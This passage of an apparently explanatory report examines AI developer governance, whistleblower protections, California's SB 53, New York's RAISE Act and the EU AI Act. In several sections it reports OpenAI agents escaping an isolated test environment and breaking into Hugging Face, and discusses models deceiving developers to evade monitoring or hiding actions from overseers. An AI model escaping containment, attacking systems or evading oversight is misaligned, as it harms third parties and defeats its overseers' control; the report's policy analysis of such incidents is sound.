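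*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) adds that the trustees receive advance notice of certain major board actions. Otherwise, Anthropic describes their job as choosing directors and giving advice. They cannot veto the release of a model. If they thought a release was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace those who refused, and the model could be on sale long before they finished. No public evidence shows that the Trust has ever blocked a release. The company itself made the decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview.

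The Trust may also be easier to overrule than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before Anthropic's stock-market listing, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The listing documents have not settled the argument. After reading them, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He thinks it looks sound for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

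Such a failsafe has a legitimate purpose, because five trustees who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions, and somebody should be able to correct them. But at Anthropic, the people who can do this are founders and staff, whose wealth depends on the company.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta rely on their own managers to decide on releases. DeepMind removed the names of its internal councils from its framework, so outsiders can no longer tell from the document who must approve a release. Meta's framework keeps the decision inside the company, and no body comparable to OpenAI's committee oversees it.

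| Body | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over a release | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Briefings on safety tests, and what the company's board receives | Can require safeguards or halt it | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Advance notice of certain board actions | Indirect, through four of seven directors | None |
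| Google DeepMind's governance function | The company | Not specified publicly | Internal review | None |
| Meta's senior managers | The company | Internal test results | Make the decision themselves | Delayed a Muse model in 2026 |

Meta's entry shows that managers can voluntarily hold back a model even without formally independent oversight. But if they change their minds, no one else at Meta has a clear duty to object.

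### November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, using its strongest formal power. It said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a statement quoted in Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft had invested billions but had no direct say in OpenAI's governance, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

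The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman had less practical power than they thought. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Besides their loyalty to Altman, employees had money at stake, because his removal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat.

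According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board was poorly informed about safety before its lack of leverage became a problem. She also discussed safety in a deposition that jurors watched at the 2026 trial (Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*).

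A board can vote for a decision and still be unable to carry it out if employees it needs refuse to work under it. OpenAI's directors made such a refusal more likely in 2023 by giving staff almost no explanation for firing Sam Altman. The company's safety committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, has an easier task because delaying a model for a few weeks threatens employees far less than losing their chief executive and a share sale. Nobody knows how staff and investors would react if the committee blocked an important model for a year.

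### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, but public shareholders did not gain control. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Trust elects most of the board, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' share lapses only if the company that holds it has fewer than three of them left in it for 90 days, followed by a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

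Investors who dislike a safety delay can therefore sell their shares but cannot replace the directors. This protects management whether it is cautious or careless. The listings of Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had much the same effect because their founders kept shares with extra votes.

Shareholders can still apply pressure through the share price, which affects staff's personal wealth and how easily the company can raise money. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, which it owes whether or not a model launches on time. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months.

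Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks and may not mislead them. Anthropic's filing warned that damage from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Such a broad warning informs investors, but it also makes it harder for them to complain later that they weren't told.

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would survive the listing. The memorandum requires OpenAI to give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change that reduces its right to appoint directors.

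### What departing staff could not say

Employees often know about a skipped test before any director does, but for years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from revealing that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After journalists exposed the terms that May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise.

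In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover many of the risks that worried the signatories, because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct and the risks were legal. The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms about risk and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed.

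Employees still feared dismissal after the terms were dropped. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, three safety researchers who later criticised its terms for outside assessors. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, reportedly by sharing it with an outside safety organisation. In an open letter, the three said they had worked with outsiders in coordination with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

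OpenAI denied this. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). The researchers had addressed their letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and others (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the additional breach was. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not make clear whether it had told the researchers what the breach was.

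### Where the law protects a report

SB 53 gives a legal right to report to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

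Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors do not qualify, even though developers use them heavily. The law does protect some safety staff, so "illusion" is too strong in their case, but a much larger group may wrongly believe that it protects them too.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's whistleblower rules also apply to these reports. They cover more people than California's SB 53, including contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. An engineer in California can use the channel, but European employment rules are unlikely to protect her from being fired.

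The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close several of California's gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect contractors and former employees. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger, which comes close to what the signatories of the 2024 letter had asked for.

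Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that another federal proposal, a House draft from June 2026, contains whistleblower protections but would override state laws on model development for three years. The final wording would determine whether California's own whistleblower protections survive.

### An engineer and a missing test

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco tests models for biological risks. The company's published safety framework requires two rounds of tests before release. She finds only one round in the logs for a model that customers are already using.

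She can report this anonymously inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to run a channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives the board information that managers might not have volunteered, though possibly months after the release.

She can also take the logs straight to the attorney general, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and her confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop her. If the company fires her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps with the hardest part of such cases, proving the company's motives, because the company usually holds that evidence.

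If she maintained the billing system and found the logs by chance, SB 53's special protection would not cover her, but California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report to a manager or a government agency about a suspected violation. If the chief executive had mentioned the second round of tests only in a speech, skipping it might not violate the framework. She would then need evidence of a catastrophic danger, which a missing test seldom provides, or of a misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits.

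SB 53 does not protect an employee who sends her company's logs to a journalist or an outside evaluator. An evaluator working inside the company may not be free to publish what she tells it, as with Apollo at OpenAI, even though it might seem a safer choice.

If her employer is listed, she has another route, because federal law protects employees of such companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If the company had told investors that it completed every required test, she could report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. She would need to reasonably believe that the statement misled investors, so a skipped test alone might not be enough.

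### Leaks, mistakes and shares

Companies have good reason to restrict what staff take outside. A file about biological tests, for example, could help somebody build a weapon. But an engineer can report the name of the test, the dates and who approved the release without copying any dangerous answers. A regulator that needs more can ask for it under secure conditions. The risk is a stronger argument against public disclosure, which the 2024 letter proposed protecting as a last resort.

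A rule against leaks can also penalize people who raise concerns. OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and Silicon reported that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said that a security memo he had shared with the board contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

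The engineer may be wrong. Another team could have run the second round, or recorded it in a system she cannot see. SB 53 protects her even if she is mistaken, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief, because people would rarely report anything if they had to be certain first. A company with good records could settle the question quickly by producing the results.

Share ownership gives staff a reason to keep quiet, since a report that delays a model may reduce their wealth. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most of their wealth remained tied to the company. If an employee has left for a competitor, people may also suspect that she wants to damage her old employer. In either case, investigators can check dated logs without trusting her motives. The Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers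 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but SB 53 offers no reward to offset an engineer's loss if her report lowers the share price.

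## Laws that turn a company's own promises into duties

The engineer in the earlier example could take her logs to the attorney general because California's SB 53 requires her employer to follow its own safety framework. The company wrote the rule about two rounds of tests, and the law made it binding.

Lawmakers who regulate this way don't need to know which tests work best, and a company can update its methods without waiting for a new statute. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a similar technique, "enforced self-regulation", in 1982. In his version, each company would write its own rules, a regulator would approve them or send them back, and breaking them would be an offence. California left out the approval step, so a company can start using its framework without an official first judging whether it is any good.

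### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That would take a computer performing a million billion operations a second about 3,200 years. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

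A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it sets capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must address every topic but can commit to very little on each. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the bill would have required a yearly outside audit, starting in 2030, of whether each developer was complying with its own protocols. The final law does not require this audit.

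Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Small developers need only include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they did under their framework, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains all this.

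If both models were above the computing threshold, this rule would have barred Google from waiting 22 days to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI from waiting six weeks to publish one on Grok 4. Calling a release experimental would not have exempted it. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and exempts only access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

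A company may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or the public. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A watchdog group or a customer can complain but cannot sue under the law. The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and avoid false statements, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

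### Changing a framework around a release

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also doesn't require a list of changes, although companies often omit important changes from their summaries.

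Suppose a company weakens a safety requirement on 1 March, releases a model on 2 March that would have failed the old requirement, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but nobody outside the company could read the rules it was following on the day of the release. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published. The law's wording supports this argument, because the duties to comply and to publish are in the same sentence and concern the same document, but no court has ruled on it. The company would also have had to publish its transparency report on 2 March, and it would be taking a risk if that report implied that it had followed the old framework.

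SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are complying with their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds in the circumstances. The defence does not cover breaking the framework itself, even if the company sincerely misread its own rules, though its sincerity might reduce the penalty.

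### Which incidents a company must report

A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
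- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the $1 billion in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The fourth kind comes closest, since the models had escaped their isolated test environment and the test was for hacking ability, not deception. But somebody would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk materially increased.

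California concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom had made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower law.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may learn about a pattern of failures at one developer that its customers can't see.

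### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to bring it into line with that law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own framework allowed it. Hochul's changes removed that ban and lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

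New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. It also requires a new office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them every year. California has no comparable body.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Generally above 10²⁵ operations |
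| Size of developer for the main duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office assessing developers | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Usually 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

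The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties that don't depend on a company's promises. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it have the same duties under the Act.

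A company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission takes its commitments into account when deciding on a fine. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has warned that they may face more requests for information. Most of the large American developers signed. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

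The Code also sets a standard for the framework's contents. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A European official can tell a signatory that its thresholds are too weak, while California's attorney general can only show that a company failed to meet the thresholds it chose. The European standard is demanding but harder to apply, because developers and officials may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

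The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply. The Commission can demand documents and information, and fine a company that supplies incorrect answers. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives California no power to test a model or take one off the market.

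### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "high" risk for cyberattacks, its first model at that level. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI missing its deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

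The dispute was over safeguards against a model that works against its developer, for example by sabotaging safety research or concealing its abilities. The Midas Project read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring these safeguards for any model at the high level for cyberattacks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" but rejected this reading. OpenAI said in the system card that a model needs the safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

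The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the same documents ambiguous.

To settle this, the attorney general would first have to decide whose reading of the framework counts. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A similar rule would make sense here, because otherwise a company could write vaguely and choose the convenient meaning later. If the system card changed the framework instead of explaining it, OpenAI would have needed to publish a modified framework with a justification. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the attorney general would still have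 to determine how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence for that.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI said it was complying with the law.

### The missing risk tiers

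In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designated as its framework under SB 53. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without properly applying the framework: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

The framework has four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Tiers run from 1 to 3, with 3 the most dangerous. For loss of control, for example, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but falls short of human experts. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects and can hide its actions from the people monitoring it.

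According to Forlini, none of the system cards for the three releases assigned a tier or had sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has different categories. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it and OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53 and said it publishes its findings in system cards and frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. It had said much the same when it published the newer framework in May.

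The framework's wording leaves OpenAI more discretion than the allegation suggests. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also promises to document its assessment results and publish details in system cards or other reports, but it doesn't explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI also labels most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

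SB 53 may require what the framework leaves out. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. If OpenAI compared Astra with the tiers, the tier it assigned is clearly part of the results, so the company should probably have published it. If OpenAI made no comparison, it would have to explain why one was not appropriate or practicable for a model whose predecessors had broken into another company.

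A reader can work out Astra's cyber tier from the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cyberattacks and its description of that level closely resembles Tier 3 in the newer framework. Nobody can work out the tier for loss of control. The system card contains some relevant evidence, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and possibly destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tests. But a model can improve on its predecessor and still be in the same tier, or in a higher one if it has also become better at avoiding detection.

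The allegation is therefore strongest for loss of control. If the attorney general agreed, he would also have to decide how to count the violations. Counting one per release would make the maximum penalty $3 million. If each release lacked three tiers, he could try to count nine violations, for up to $9 million, but a court might treat each system card as a single failure.

Assigning the missing tiers, such as placing Astra in Tier 2 for loss of control, would also not tell the public which safeguards OpenAI had to use. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to different safeguards for each tier, but the framework does not list them. OpenAI promises only to adapt its safeguards to a model's capabilities and to hold the model back if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

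### No known case under SB 53

California has not announced any enforcement action over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean the office rejected the Midas Project's claims.

The California attorney general's office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). It sued in November under consumer protection and public nuisance law. Neither that article nor Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* mentions a claim under SB 53.

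Bonta may have preferred general laws because SB 53 fits the attack badly, not because he considers it useless. Under those laws, he can seek a court order to make OpenAI test its models safely, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. But because the state has never visibly used SB 53, companies have little idea how strictly officials will read their frameworks or how specific a promise has to be before the attorney general will enforce it.

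### Whether companies will promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking a promise, it has a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to 20 days of outside testing breaks the law if it stops after 15. One that commits only to "appropriate" testing could probably stop after 15 days without breaking the law, so the more careful developer faces the greater legal risk.

Days after OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack, experts said the models involved might have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policies required it to pause their development, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*. That requirement is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI has designated for SB 53, contains no equivalent promise. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as including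 practices that go beyond legal requirements, so it could argue that California cannot enforce them.

A company can have good reasons for keeping two documents. Regulators want particular topics covered in a particular way, and a company may want to try stricter rules without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But keeping two documents may leave some of OpenAI's strongest promises outside the law that was meant to make promises binding. SB 53 still applies to any misleading claims OpenAI makes about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

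Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 causes companies to weaken their frameworks. Developers were already weakening them before 2026, while a breach still carried no fine. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, but it gave competition as the reason.

The fines are probably too small relative to these companies' revenue to change their behavior much. A company's lawyers may worry more about subpoenas, bad publicity and other lawsuits in which the broken promise could serve as evidence.

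SB 53 may also raise the standards of the least open developers, while making the most ambitious ones more cautious about what they promise. Before 2026, a large developer could publish no framework, or publish a draft and miss its own deadline for replacing it, as xAI did. Now it must have a framework, review it every year and report on each deployment.

Lawmakers can reduce companies' temptation to promise less by setting a minimum that every framework must meet. A company then gains nothing by deleting a promise that the minimum already covers. Europe's Code does this to some extent, and New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have too.

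### Models in internal use

People often treat the July break-in as evidence that the law applies only to released models. This is true of SB 53's transparency reports. OpenAI did not have to publish one on the research model that carried out much of the attack, because it had not made the model available to anyone outside the company.

Other parts of SB 53 do cover internal use. A framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company. Incident reporting also applies to unreleased models, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use. The Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported because it caused too little harm. Extending SB 53 to every internal test would not have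 changed that unless lawmakers had also lowered the threshold for harm.

The rules on internal use are weaker than they look because each developer decides how much its framework covers. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where a model might get around oversight, but it does not specify which cases. To show that OpenAI should have assessed the July research model under its framework, the attorney general would have to show that the model fell into one of those cases.

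Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. An agent can break out of a test, attack a company and be shut down well within three months. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what later happens.

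Europe has a similar problem because its rules apply to models that a developer places on the market. An explanatory passage in the AI Act exempts models used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the Union. A developer preparing a model for sale has duties before the model is released. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen during training, and the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. These duties may not apply to a research model that the developer never intends to sell.

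### What California may do next

Under the recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026, the state's baseline standards would apply from training onwards, so the law would no longer rely only on a company's own promises. A company could still promise more in its own framework, but could not choose a lower standard.

A new shutdown power would let officials order a developer to stop a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate what went wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models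 down, which is sensible because an order to stop a model is useless if the company can't reliably obey it.

The state might also choose which auditor evaluates which company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters. The proposal resembles the system the economists tested in Gujarat.

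The recommendations would let the state impose limits on AI systems that design their successors and would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. These rules are the clearest departure from SB 53's approach to internal use because they would apply to work that may never lead to a release.

None of this is law. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) quotes mostly supporters, some of whom want faster action. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use the powers he already has. Developers will probably press hardest on details such as how much evidence an official needs before ordering a shutdown. If officials wait for certainty, they may act too late, but acting on a false alarm could cut off a service that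 hospitals and companies rely on.

### Washington and the states

Congress could override all these state laws. Newsom justified signing SB 53 partly by the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts (displaces) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

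Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers need one set of rules, because a model released in California is usually available in New York on the same day. Opponents reply that Congress has repeatedly tried to remove state rules without agreeing on replacements. In July 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt to remove state rules, this time in a defence bill. They wrote that states must be able to use existing laws and create new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’ Authority*. Congress left the provision out of the final bill.

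In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise it called "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology explains that Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, into a federal framework. Developers would then have a single set of rules that kept what the states had built. The public would be worse off if the federal version froze those laws in their early form, before states had fixed the weaknesses that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The House draft from that month would override state laws for three years, which is a long time in this industry.

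The effect of any pre-emption clause will depend heavily on its wording. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California could no longer enforce OpenAI's framework under SB 53, but Bonta's lawsuit could probably continue because it relies on laws that apply to every business.

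## Lawsuits over safety claims and harm

Bonta is suing OpenAI under California laws that long predate language models. General law applies when a company misleads people about its own conduct or injures them with something dangerous it built, though none of the laws in the suit requires a company to keep a safety promise as such. The California Attorney General reminded AI businesses in two legal advisories in 2025 that existing state law applied to them.

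A company can be sued over misleading statements it makes outside its advertisements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters about working conditions there. A Californian, Marc Kasky, alleged that Nike's account was false and sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta is now using. Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and so had full free-speech protection. California's Supreme Court disagreed in 2002, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to people who might buy its shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were true. A developer's blog post about how it tests its models is a similar statement, so Nike's defence would probably fail there too.

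A promise can also become a contract if each side gives the other something. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California is an example, because the attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring. The White House commitments are almost certainly not contracts, because the government gave the companies nothing in return and everyone called the commitments voluntary.

### When a safety claim is deceptive

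Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

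In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths that families had linked to ChatGPT. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, responded, "Safety is our highest priority," according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

The FTC would have little trouble showing materiality, because it presumes that consumers care about safety claims. It would also have a fair case on the audience, because Taylor was speaking days after parents had sued over their teenage son's suicide. A worried parent might reasonably take him to mean that OpenAI would not put a launch date ahead of protecting children from a known danger.

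The FTC would struggle to show that the sentence was misleading, because it's hard to name a fact that would prove it false. Courts call vague self-praise "puffery" and assume that reasonable people discount it. Taylor could also say that he was giving his opinion of the company's values. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or knows of facts that undercut it and withholds them. But the claim would probably fail unless the FTC had evidence such as minutes from that September showing that directors knowingly accepted a danger for the sake of revenue.

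More specific statements give a company less room.

| Statement | What would show that it was misleading | The company's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our highest priority" | Records of leaders knowingly putting revenue first | It is opinion, or too vague to rely on |
| OpenAI's assurances, as California describes them, that it monitored experimental models and tested them in secure environments | Logs of gaps in the controls that staff already knew about | The controls existed, and failed unexpectedly |
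| OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power for research on controlling very intelligent AI | Messages showing that managers never meant to provide it | It was a promise about the future, and its four years are not over |

A company's promise about the future is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, and can become deceptive if the company decides to drop it but leaves it on its website. Breaking a promise isn't necessarily deceptive, since the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. The proof of either kind of deception is in internal messages, so a clear deadline makes a breach easy to see but does little to prove deception.

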